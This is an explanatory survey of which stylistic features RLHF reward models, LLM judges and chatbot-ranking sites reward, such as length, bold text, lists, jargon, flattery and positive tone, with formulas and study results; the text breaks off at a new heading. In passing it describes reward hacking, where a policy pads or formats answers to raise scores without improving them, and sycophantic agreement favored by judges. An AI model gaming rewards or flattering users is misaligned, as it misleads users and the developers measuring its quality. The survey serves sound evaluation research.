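# Which rhetorical structures reward models learn to prefer, and why that matters

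## How reward models are trained and what counts as a preference for style

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number predicting how much human raters would like the answer. Companies that build chatbots use these scores late in training to steer a language model toward answers that people like. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It exists because nobody can write a formula for a good letter of condolence or a clear account of inflation, but most people can compare two attempts and pick the better one.

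A reward model's scores depend on how an answer is written as well as on its claims. For example, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that reward models favor vague or jargon-heavy versions of an answer much more often than people do. Here, saying that a reward model "favors" or "prefers" one answer to another means only that it gives that answer a higher score.

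### From raters' choices to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which one a rater chose and which one the rater rejected. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how these pairs were collected for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. About 40 hired contractors ranked four to nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, which leaves a lot of room for individual taste or chance.

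Later projects have asked more of their raters. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public NVIDIA dataset of some 40,000 pairs, contains three to five independent judgments of each pair on a six-step scale, with a sentence or two of justification. Its guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, which includes readable formatting such as a suitable list or table. Length has no direct weight in most cases, but raters should slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers.

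Developers usually train reward models on which response an annotator preferred and discard how strongly they preferred it, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Under the NVIDIA guidelines, a minor difference in formatting should be rated only "slightly better", and a large difference in helpfulness "much better". Once developers reduce both ratings to chosen and rejected, a choice based on formatting counts as much as one based on accuracy. Meta added preference strength back for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 when the gains shrank.

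To build the network, developers usually take a finished language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA's engineers started from a chat model with 72 billion parameters. They then fitted it to human preference pairs with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

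P(A chosen over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ converts a score gap into a probability. Equal scores give a predicted even split. If A leads by 1, the predicted chance that raters choose it is 73%, and if it leads by 3, the chance is 95%. Each pair in the training data has a penalty of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty over the whole dataset. Because the formula uses only gaps, adding 10 to every score would change nothing, and a score can be interpreted only by comparing it with other scores.

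The same arithmetic can measure a mild preference for style. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers that differ only in layout and choose the bulleted one six times in ten. The score gap that best fits their choices is about 0.4, and a reward model that learns the pattern will add roughly that much to the score of a bulleted answer.

Real pairs usually differ in several ways at once. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give an example from PRISM, a public collection of human feedback. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, as of its last update, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, which was right, while the first was out of date.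 The second was also longer, in full sentences, and hedged (worded to signal uncertainty). The data doesn't record which of these differences led to the rater's choice.

A reward model scores an answer using a language model's representation of it, which is a long list of numbers (4,096 in a small model such as LLaMA 7B). In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and Liu and colleagues show that training then amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected answers. Any property that the numbers capture and that appears more often in chosen answers can get a positive weight, even if no rater cared about it.

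### From the score to a chatbot

Researchers call the language model that they train to score well the policy. There are three main routes from preferences to its behavior:

- In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model and works on the preference pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.
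- In best-of-n sampling the policy stays as it is and writes n answers, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

A taste for certain wording can pass through any of these routes, and training can enlarge one that began small.

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so many developers also use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to choose the better of two answers. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat ability. Its criteria include depth and level of detail, which the judge has to reconcile with a later instruction to ignore length. The term preference model covers both reward models and LLM judges.

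Both are in current use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, uses a publicly available reward model for open-ended quality, which no program can check. It runs that stage last because a learned score invites reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score without improving at what the developers wanted to measure. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the verdicts of a generative reward model, a language model that writes its assessment as text, and comparing candidate models with a separate judge. The team calibrated both against human labels, so human choices can still determine what is rewarded even when machines make the comparisons.

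### One answer in six versions

Take a question with a short answer: at what temperature does water boil at 3,000 meters, and why?

| Version | Text | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 meters, because air pressure is lower there. | (baseline) |
| Bulleted and bold | • **Boiling point at 3,000 meters:** about 90 °C • **Cause:** lower air pressure | Layout |
| Padded | When it comes to the question of boiling water at altitude, it is worth noting that water boils at a temperature of about 90 °C at an altitude of 3,000 meters, and the reason for this is that the air pressure is lower there. | Length |
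| Contrastive | Water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 meters because of lower air pressure, not colder air. | Contrast and emphasis |
| Overconfident | Water always boils at exactly 90 °C at 3,000 meters. The cause is, without question, lower air pressure. | Confidence |
| Hedged | I think water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 meters, possibly because air pressure is lower there. | Confidence |

Two other families, flattery and vagueness, are harder to illustrate with a bare fact. Flattery praises the person asking or agrees with them too readily ("What a perceptive question!"). Vagueness replaces a few specific claims with many general ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues give the example of a question about the benefits of exercise. The specific answer is about visceral fat, inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague answer is that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being".

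A preference for one of these features is independent of content if the score still favors the feature when both versions make the same claims, give the same support for them and answer the question equally fully. The six versions meet that condition to different degrees. The bulleted and padded versions meet it well because they don't change the claims. The contrastive version meets it roughly, since it adds a denial that cold air is the cause. The hedged and overconfident versions meet it only if the stated degree of certainty counts as style, because a hedge tells the reader how sure the writer is. The overconfident version is also false as written, since air pressure at a given height varies with the weather, and the boiling point varies with it. The vague version hardly meets the condition at all, because it leaves things out.

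### Three yardsticks for calling a preference a bias

A reward model's preference for lists over prose with the same content isn't necessarily a flaw. Someone assembling a shelf is better off with numbered steps than with a paragraph, so a rater who chooses the steps is judging quality. Lambert defends style more broadly, arguing that it is closely tied to the information and that a model provides value by being more enjoyable to use.

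Lambert also prints two answers from the Tülu 3 family of open models to the question of what RLHF is. The first, from before preference training, is four paragraphs of prose. The second, from after training with a form of DPO that corrects for length, is longer despite that correction and contains three lists, whose thirteen items all open in bold. Lambert says the two answers contain similar information. A student revising for an exam might well want the second answer, but someone asking out of passing curiosity might not.

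Whether such a preference counts as a bias depends on the standard of comparison, and researchers use different ones.

One standard for judging a preference model is what raters choose. Bharadwaj and colleagues take the majority vote of three people on each pair and count how often the model disagrees with it. On their view, a good preference model should favor lists about as often as people do, which may be far from half the time. This standard is easy to measure, but it depends on who votes. Ouyang and colleagues said that InstructGPT followed the preferences of their contractors and researchers, and did not claim that it represented human values at large. A vote also doesn't correct an error that the voters share. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that a rater may reward confidence in a wrong answer.

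A second standard is what a careful reader with the time and knowledge to check would choose. Lambert observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly, but a careful reader would discount that feeling. Wang and colleagues try to produce such readers with guidelines that encourage raters to verify claims on the web and that favor answers admitting uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. Nobody can observe this ideal reader directly, so researchers have to approximate one with experts, better instructions or more time, and each approximation is open to dispute.

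The third is what is true. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, among them the one that the Rufus-Air developers used, on questions with known answers. For a reward model capable of the task, they set out the order in which the scores ought to fall:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect, hedged) ≥ r(incorrect)

By this standard, a reward model may score the hedged answer about boiling water below the plain one, because the plain one is right. The model is at fault if a hedge lowers a correct answer's score below an incorrect one's, or if a wrong answer scores higher for being blunt. Fein and colleagues treat length similarly. They require that length not affect the score when correctness is the same, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead, but they don't require long and short answers to score alike in general.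 Truth is the firmest of the three standards and the narrowest, since it can't determine whether a condolence letter should be warm or brief, or whether two correct answers should be written as prose or as bullets.

Whether a reward model counts as biased can depend on the standard used. If hurried raters prefer a padded answer about boiling water, a reward model that scores it higher matches their preferences but not those of a careful reader. A finding of bias is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the researchers applied.

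### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied these preferences in several ways, and each method suits a different question.

- Votes and preference datasets: do people choose answers with a given feature more often? The answers in a pair usually differ in many respects at once, as in the South African example, so the feature may only accompany the real cause.
- Experiments that rewrite an answer and keep its content: does the feature itself move the score? The result is only as good as the rewrite, and a contrast or a hedge is harder to isolate than a bullet point.
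- Automated searches: which preferences has nobody thought to test for?
- Training runs: does a policy take up the favored wording, and how far does it go?
- Observation of released models: do the chatbots that people use write this way? Their developers seldom publish enough to show which stage of training was responsible.
- Experiments on readers: does the wording change what people believe, and does it make them more or less accurate?
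- Attempts at repair: can developers remove a preference without making the reward model worse at telling good answers from bad?

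## What votes and preference datasets show

Longer answers and answers with more bold text tend to win on websites where people compare chatbots, which have collected hundreds of thousands of votes. As with the two answers about South Africa's president, the votes alone don't show which difference mattered. Researchers try to separate the possible causes with regression, which estimates how well each feature of an answer predicts the votes when the other measured features stay the same.

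### Adding style to a ranking of chatbots

The best-known site where people vote on chatbot answers is Arena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley-Terry formula that developers use for reward models, but it scores each chatbot rather than each answer.

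In 2024 the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Anthropic's Claude models surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post from the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction called style control. It adds differences in style to the formula:

P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two chatbots. Each Δ is the difference between their answers in one feature, such as length, and each γ is the weight of that feature. A logistic regression jointly estimates the strengths and weights that best predict the votes. If long answers win more often than the chatbots' strengths would predict, the weight for length is positive, and wordy chatbots get lower strengths than they would if length were left out.

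LMSYS controlled for length and for the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. For each measure, it divided the difference between the two answers by their total. A gap of 20 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) thus counts far more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The idea came from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which made a similar correction to an automated test judged by an LLM.

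Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249. An answer had 28% higher odds of winning if it was one standard deviation longer than the other, which is a typical difference between two answers. Between equally strong chatbots, the longer answer would then win 56% of the time instead of 50%. The weights for lists, headings and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031, which correspond to 2% to 3% higher odds. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

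Other teams extended the method. In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A language model labeled each answer's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the team attributed to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. The data company Scale AI built a leaderboard from votes cast during ordinary chats. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

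Arena still uses style control, which its *FAQ* describes as an extension of the Bradley-Terry model, and publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without it. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the search leaderboard stopped applying style control by default in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from comparisons inserted into one-on-one chats and added two more terms to the regression. One corrects for voters' tendency to choose the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of chatbots from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

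### The French Compar:IA votes

The French government runs a similar site called Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analyzed 137,293 French-language votes that picked a winner, and compared 116 chatbots. Some users kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers measured only the text on screen at the time of the vote.

They fitted the regression with each formatting feature alone, then with all five, and then with all five plus length and several measures of language. The table shows how an answer's odds of winning change when it exceeds its rival by one standard deviation in a feature. All figures are adjusted for which chatbot wrote each answer.

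| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

A change in odds is larger than the matching change in probability, so these effects give an answer only a slight advantage in any one vote. An answer with a 50% chance of winning has odds of 1 to 1. Raising those odds by 11% gives 1.11 to 1, and the chance of winning becomes 1.11 / 2.11, or about 52.6%. From the same starting point, the 19% increase for bold text raises the chance to 54.3%, and the increase for vocabulary variety raises it to 53.9%.

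Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 tokens. Unlike most of the other features, it is almost unrelated to an answer's length. It still predicted votes when the researchers left out common function words (+11.7%) or capitalized words (+13.3%), the latter being a rough way to exclude names. An answer full of subject-specific terms would also score high, so they don't conclude that voters enjoy rich language.

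An answer with longer sentences had 23.7% higher odds of winning, but this figure fell to 2.3% and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for which chatbot wrote the answer. Chatbots that write long sentences win more votes, but apparently for other reasons. The figures for bold text and vocabulary variety also fell, from 29.1% and 32.3%, but remained well above zero.

The figure for bold text also depended on the setting. It was 15.8% when people voted after a single question and 3.1% when they voted later in a conversation, while the figure for vocabulary variety changed little (16.2% and 13.7%). Voters who have seen only one answer from each chatbot may rely more on visible structure because they have little else to judge by. But users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or habits. Bold text was associated with winning in eight of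 nine kinds of task. The exception was translation, where emphasis has no obvious purpose, although the estimate for translation was not clearly different from zero.

On the French platform Compar:IA, bold text had a larger weight than length, whereas LMSYS had found a far larger weight for length than for bold text. The sizes of the weights aren't comparable between the two studies, because Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference between two answers, while LMSYS divided that difference by the two answers' total. The Compar:IA regression also included vocabulary and sentence measures that overlap with length, and adding them reduced length's weight.

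Small advantages per vote can still move a chatbot a long way in a ranking, since many chatbots are close in strength. With all the features included, 36 of the 116 chatbots moved by ten places or more. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Compar:IA's public leaderboard has its own style control, which is on by default. On July 27, 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

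### Why overlapping features are hard to separate

The figures in the table shrink from left to right because features of style tend to come together. Long answers usually have more lists, headings and bold text than short ones. When a regression includes only one of these features, its weight also reflects the others:

weight of lists alone ≈ own weight of lists + (weight of length × extra length that comes with lists)

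A regression that leaves out length can credit lists with the effect of length. Suppose voters don't care about lists, length has a weight of 0.25, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists is typically 0.4 standard deviations longer. Without length in the regression, lists will get a weight of about 0.10, as if they raised the odds of winning by 10%. Something similar happened at LMSYS, where adding length to a regression reduced the weight of lists from 0.111 to 0.031.

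Including both length and bullets in a regression helps separate their effects only to the extent that the data contains long answers in plain prose and short answers with bullets. The regression has to estimate the separate weights from these answers, which may be unusual in other ways, such as being stories or shopping lists.

Another problem is that voters may care about completeness, which token count measures only roughly. If complete answers also tend to have more bold text than other answers of the same length, bold text will get a positive weight even if no voter notices it. More votes would make that weight more precise but no closer to the effect of bold text itself. Bold text kept a positive weight in nearly every version of the French regression, so it is the formatting feature most likely to have an effect of its own. Even so, Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading that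 weight as the effect of adding bold text to an otherwise unchanged answer.

### The argument that style is a sign of quality

People may prefer some styles partly because they make answers better, as numbered steps do for someone assembling a shelf. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signals in teaching materials improved learning on average. A chatbot that organizes its answers well may also be more capable in general. If so, style control would penalize good chatbots for organizing their answers well.

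The two 2024 methods describe length differently. LMSYS treats it as a confounder, something that accompanies a chatbot's strength and distorts the measurement of it. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* treats it as an undesirable mediator, a way for a chatbot to get more votes that it shouldn't get credit for. Whether it is undesirable depends on what the extra words do. An answer may be longer because it repeats itself or because it warns about a drug interaction, and a token count doesn't distinguish the two. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning problem, where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

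On Compar:IA, chatbots that use more formatting have higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because formatting attracts votes or because better chatbots format more.

Scale AI's results for loading time show that a feature's weight may not reflect a direct preference for it. Answers that took longer to load won more often, though people presumably don't enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but adds that an unmeasured difference could also explain the pattern. For example, slower models may write better answers to some questions, in which case the correction for loading time unfairly lowers their scores.

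Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether correcting a vote-based ranking for formatting makes it agree better with benchmarks (standard tests with scored answers), as it should if formatting wins votes without reflecting ability. They compared the raw and corrected rankings with seven benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. The corrected ranking agreed slightly less well with each of the seven. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the correction lowered the rank correlation from 0.717 to 0.703, where 1 would mean the same order. Correcting for all the measured features lowered it to 0.635.

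None of these differences was statistically significant, and each comparison covered 10 to 38 chatbots. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved furthest on the public leaderboard, weren't in the Epoch comparison. Benchmarks also leave out much of what people want from a chatbot, such as tactful advice or a clear explanation. The results therefore don't show that style is a sign of ability, but they are a reason not to present a corrected ranking as the true order of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the corrected and uncorrected rankings.

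Even a reliable sign of quality can be a poor thing to reward. Suppose chatbots that use bold text give better answers on average. A reward model could then predict raters' choices more accurately by scoring bold text higher. But a policy in training can add bold text to any answer, and once it does, bold text no longer distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Zilinskas and colleagues raise a similar worry about leaderboards, which may encourage developers to make answers look more impressive.

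### Style in the data that trains reward models

The same imbalances appear in data that developers use to train reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection, which combines several public preference datasets and underlies many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had a list or similar structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

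These shares correspond to Bradley-Terry score gaps of about 0.64 and 0.18. Unlike the Compar:IA figures, the shares are simple counts, with no correction for length, the model that wrote the answer, or anything else, so the 65.5% also reflects anything else that made the structured answers better.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues used a language model to label answers in a preference dataset from Anthropic for features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user. They then used logistic regression to predict from these labels which answers raters had chosen. Agreement with the user's views was among the strongest predictors. More recent work reports odds ratios for contrast constructions, and uses networks called sparse autoencoders to find features that nobody had listed in advance.

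These studies describe what is in the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, asked what a reward model takes from it. They trained the same small model on 25 different samples of a dataset, with each preference pair included in 20 samples and left out of the other five. For every pair, they compared the average probability that the reward models gave to the rater's choice in the two situations:

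memorization = P(correct choice, pair in training data) − P(correct choice, pair left out)

If the reward models give the rater's choice a probability of 0.9 after training on the pair and 0.4 without training on it, the memorization score is the difference, 0.5. The models have learned that pair as a special case, because training on the other pairs did not lead them to predict the rater's choice. The researchers then trained a separate network to predict these scores from 84 features of each answer and from information about the raters and the chatbots.

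One of the two datasets, PRISM, contains answers from 21 chatbots, and the strongest predictor there was which chatbot had written each answer. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, so they must have identified the chatbots from the text. They gave higher scores to the chatbots that people generally preferred. When a rater had rejected a popular chatbot's answer, the reward models predicted the rater's choice much less accurately, unless the pair had been in their training data. They had apparently learned to favor the way some chatbots write and then memorized the exceptions.

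The habit has some basis, since people did prefer those chatbots overall. But a reward model that relies on it will score poor answers too high when their style is familiar and good answers too low when it isn't. On new pairs, the reward models also relied too heavily on length and whether the answer complied with the request.

In the other dataset, COMMUNITY, all the answers to a given message came from the same chatbot, so the reward models couldn't use that shortcut. Instead, they memorized choices by raters with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in English proficiency or conversation topics that would explain this. In PRISM, memorization was also concentrated on pairs where the rater had a strong preference, although memorization would seem more useful for close calls. The main experiments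 used reward models with about a billion parameters, and a smaller set of runs with a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

The shortcut is even easier when one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, as some developers arrange to avoid paying for human ratings. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) examines such data for direct preference optimization and finds that length alone often distinguished chosen answers from rejected ones, and that a simple classifier could separate them by style. A policy can then reduce its training penalty by imitating one model's habits, regardless of the quality of the answers. The researchers couldn't remove those habits from a large, varied dataset to measure their effect directly, so they proposed an indirect test that draws answers from a wider range of models so that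 no single style marks the chosen ones.

Fein and colleagues tested whether trained reward models favor text typical of particular language models. Using answers from 24 language models to real users' questions, they measured how typical each answer was of a given model and compared that with the answer's reward score. The two were correlated for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, three model families common in public preference data. The correlation was about as strong in leading reward models as in an older, weaker one.

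## Experiments that rewrite an answer and keep its content

Votes and preference datasets show which features winning answers tend to have, but not how the same answer would have done without one of them. To find out, researchers ask a language model to rewrite an answer, changing one feature but keeping the content, and then compare the scores of the two versions. The main difficulty is that the language model usually changes other things too.

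### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, showed that a rewrite can change more than the feature being tested. They tested whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't matter to a reward model. They added typos to the reviews that did, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, although the instructions told it to change nothing else. One review scored −7.6 before the rewrite and −5.6 after it. The reward model was almost certainly responding to the typos, but anyone comparing only those two scores would attribute the 2-point difference to the opening vowel.

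Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), adds a second rewrite. To measure the effect of a list, for example, a researcher would:

1. take an answer written in prose;
2. have a language model rewrite it as a list and change nothing else;
3. have the model turn that list back into prose, again changing nothing else;
4. subtract the score of the new prose version from the score of the list, ignoring the original answer;
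5. repeat this for many answers and average the differences.

If the original answer already contains a list, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. Either way, the calculation is:

effect of the feature = average of [r(rewrite with the feature) − r(rewrite without it)]

Both versions have now passed through the rewriting model, so both have correct spelling. GPT-4o's second rewrite of the film review began with a vowel again and scored −5.6, the same as the first rewrite, so the estimated effect is zero. As Reber and colleagues misspelled more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to it.

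Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average under two conditions. The rewriting model must make the same kinds of unwanted changes in both directions, as GPT-4o did with typos. Those changes must also have the same effect on the score whether or not the feature is present.

Length is harder to change without altering content than an opening vowel is. A model may add facts when it lengthens an answer and drop some when it shortens one. Because these changes go in opposite directions, a second rewrite doesn't cancel them, and RATE's estimate of the effect of length includes them. No test can prove that a rewrite has kept the content, and Reber and colleagues rely on reading samples.

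RATE measured much smaller effects of length in leading reward models of 2024 than a simple comparison of existing long and short answers suggested. The RATE paper concluded that the well-known bias toward long answers might be mostly an artifact of that kind of comparison.

### Skew rate and miscalibration rate

RATE produces pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, known as counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and their coauthors summarize a preference model's choices between them with two measures:

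skew rate = pairs in which the model favors the version with the feature ÷ all pairs

miscalibration rate = pairs in which the model and most human raters choose differently ÷ all pairs

Suppose a reward model and a group of raters compare ten pairs, each with one list and one prose version of the same answer.

| Pairs | Reward model's choice | Raters' majority choice | Same choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
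| 1 to 5 | List | List | Yes |
| 6 to 8 | List | Prose | No |
| 9 | Prose | List | No |
| 10 | Prose | Prose | Yes |

The reward model favors the list in eight of the ten pairs, so its skew rate is 80%. The raters favor it in six, so their skew rate is 60%. The two disagree on four pairs, so the miscalibration rate is 40%. This is twice the 20-point gap between the skew rates because the disagreement on pair 9 offsets one of the others in that gap but counts as an error in the miscalibration rate.

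A high skew rate with a low miscalibration rate means that people like the feature too. If the raters had chosen the list in pairs 1 to 8, the reward model's skew rate would still be 80%, but its miscalibration rate would be zero. A reward model that chose the list in five of the ten pairs would look neutral, but it would disagree with those raters on at least three pairs.

### Tests of five features

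Bharadwaj and colleagues used RATE to test structure, length, jargon, flattery and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. The questions for the first three came from Chatbot Arena. The team generated questions that express an opinion to test flattery, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. They tested vagueness with technical questions about language research, where a broad answer is clearly worse than a specific one. GPT-4o wrote and rewrote the answers, and three people judged each pair.

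The team tested four open reward models trained on the Skywork collection. On average, these models favored the structured version 89.5% of the time, but their miscalibration rate for structure was only about 15%, because people chose structured versions about as often. By contrast, the models favored the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people favored it only 33.7% of the time.

Miscalibration was above 50% for both vagueness and jargon. The reward models favored the version with jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which sounds balanced, but people favored it in only 20.9%. If the two sets of choices had those rates and were otherwise unrelated, they would disagree on 49% of pairs:

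0.475 × (1 − 0.209) + 0.209 × (1 − 0.475) ≈ 0.49

The reward models therefore did no better than chance at predicting when people would accept jargon. By the same calculation, if the reward models and people each chose the structured version 89.5% of the time regardless of the question, they would disagree on only 19% of pairs. The actual miscalibration rate for structure was about 15%, which is not much lower. It shows that the reward models generally prefer structure, as people do, but it is only weak evidence that they can identify when a list suits the question.

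The team also correlated the difference in a feature between two versions with the choice between them. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was +0.36 for a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's. The reward model tended to choose the version with more of the feature, and people tended slightly to choose the one with less.

Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) favored the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, though often in different pairs.

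The human judgments are an unreliable standard for some features. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped pairs without a clear majority and scored agreement on the rest as 1 when all three raters agreed and two-thirds when they split two to one. Agreement on length averaged 71.9%, which implies that the raters were unanimous on only about 16% of pairs, below the 25% expected if all three had flipped coins. For vagueness, the raters were unanimous on about 57% of pairs, but they were the researchers, who knew the experiment's purpose.

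Some rewrites also changed more than the intended feature. In the length example, the longer answer about exercise recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which the shorter one doesn't mention. In the vagueness example, the specific answer is in continuous prose, while the vague one covers eight labeled topics, so a reward model that favors lists might choose the vague one for its layout. The instruction for adding jargon is to use language suited to experts, and the instruction for removing it is to use language that non-experts can easily understand, so neither version is neutral.

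The paper's appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This may be a printing mistake, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the supposedly unstructured answers could have kept their lists.

### Length in newer reward models

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for long answers, and some seem to have overcorrected. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on grade-school math problems, where a program can check the result. For each problem, they collected a correct solution and an incorrect one of about the same length (171 and 184 words on average). They then had a small Llama model expand the correct solution to 477 words on average without changing its result.

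If length didn't matter, a reward model would choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one was short or long. The table shows how often each model chose the correct solution.

| Reward model | Correct solution short | Correct solution long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
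| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model, built on a small network called DeBERTa, was no better than chance at choosing the correct solution when the solutions had similar lengths. It chose the correct solution much more often when that solution was long, apparently because of the length. The four newer models had the opposite bias and chose the correct solution less often when it was long. The AllenAI model, for example, chose the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was short and 44% of the time when the correct one was long.

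The same newer models still tended to give higher scores to longer answers on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the older model. These correlations mix answers to many different questions, some of which need long answers. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same question, the average correlation for the newer models was between −0.06 and +0.13. A reward model can therefore appear to favor length across a dataset and still penalize padding in a particular answer.

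### Styles typical of particular language models

Fein and colleagues' finding that reward scores rise with text typical of certain language models came from a comparison of existing answers. They began with the probability that a language model assigns to an answer, which is higher when the wording resembles what the model itself would write. An easy or conventional answer is probable under every model, so they subtracted the median for the other models:

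typicality for model m = s(m) − median of s for the other models

Here s is the logarithm of the probability, divided by the length of the text in bytes. The average correlation between typicality and reward was weak, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but some correlations were stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text more typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

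The AllenAI reward model is built on Llama 3.1, but its scores correlated more strongly with text typical of Qwen2.5 (0.27) than with text typical of Llama 3.1 (0.11). This doesn't fit well with the idea that reward models favor the style of their base model. Shared training data could produce this pattern. Another possibility is that answers resembling Qwen2.5's are better in ways the researchers didn't measure. They could test this by rewriting answers from one model's style into another's.

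### A more positive tone

Tone affected one older reward model even when the meaning stayed roughly the same. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that OpenAssistant had trained partly on Anthropic's preference data. The model used the same small DeBERTa network as the older model in the math test. A language model reworded a random 1% of the 160,800 pairs, changing the tone and keeping the meaning. A second program checked that the original and reworded texts had similar meanings, and a third labeled features such as eloquence and positivity in both.

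The reward model had agreed with the human choice in 74% of the original pairs. After the rewording it agreed in 71%. The researchers then looked for changes that predicted new errors, leaving out pairs where the labels for helpfulness or harmlessness had changed. Only changes in positivity did so reliably. The odds of a new error were 1.13 times as high when the chosen answer became less positive, and 1.12 times as high when the rejected answer became more positive. (For the second result, the paper's text says "chosen", but its notation refers to the rejected answer.)

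The effects are small. If 5% of pairs would otherwise have become errors, multiplying the odds by 1.13 would raise the share to 5.6%. Revel and colleagues also rewrote each answer only once, so other unwanted changes may have contributed to the 3-point drop.

### Setting style against correctness

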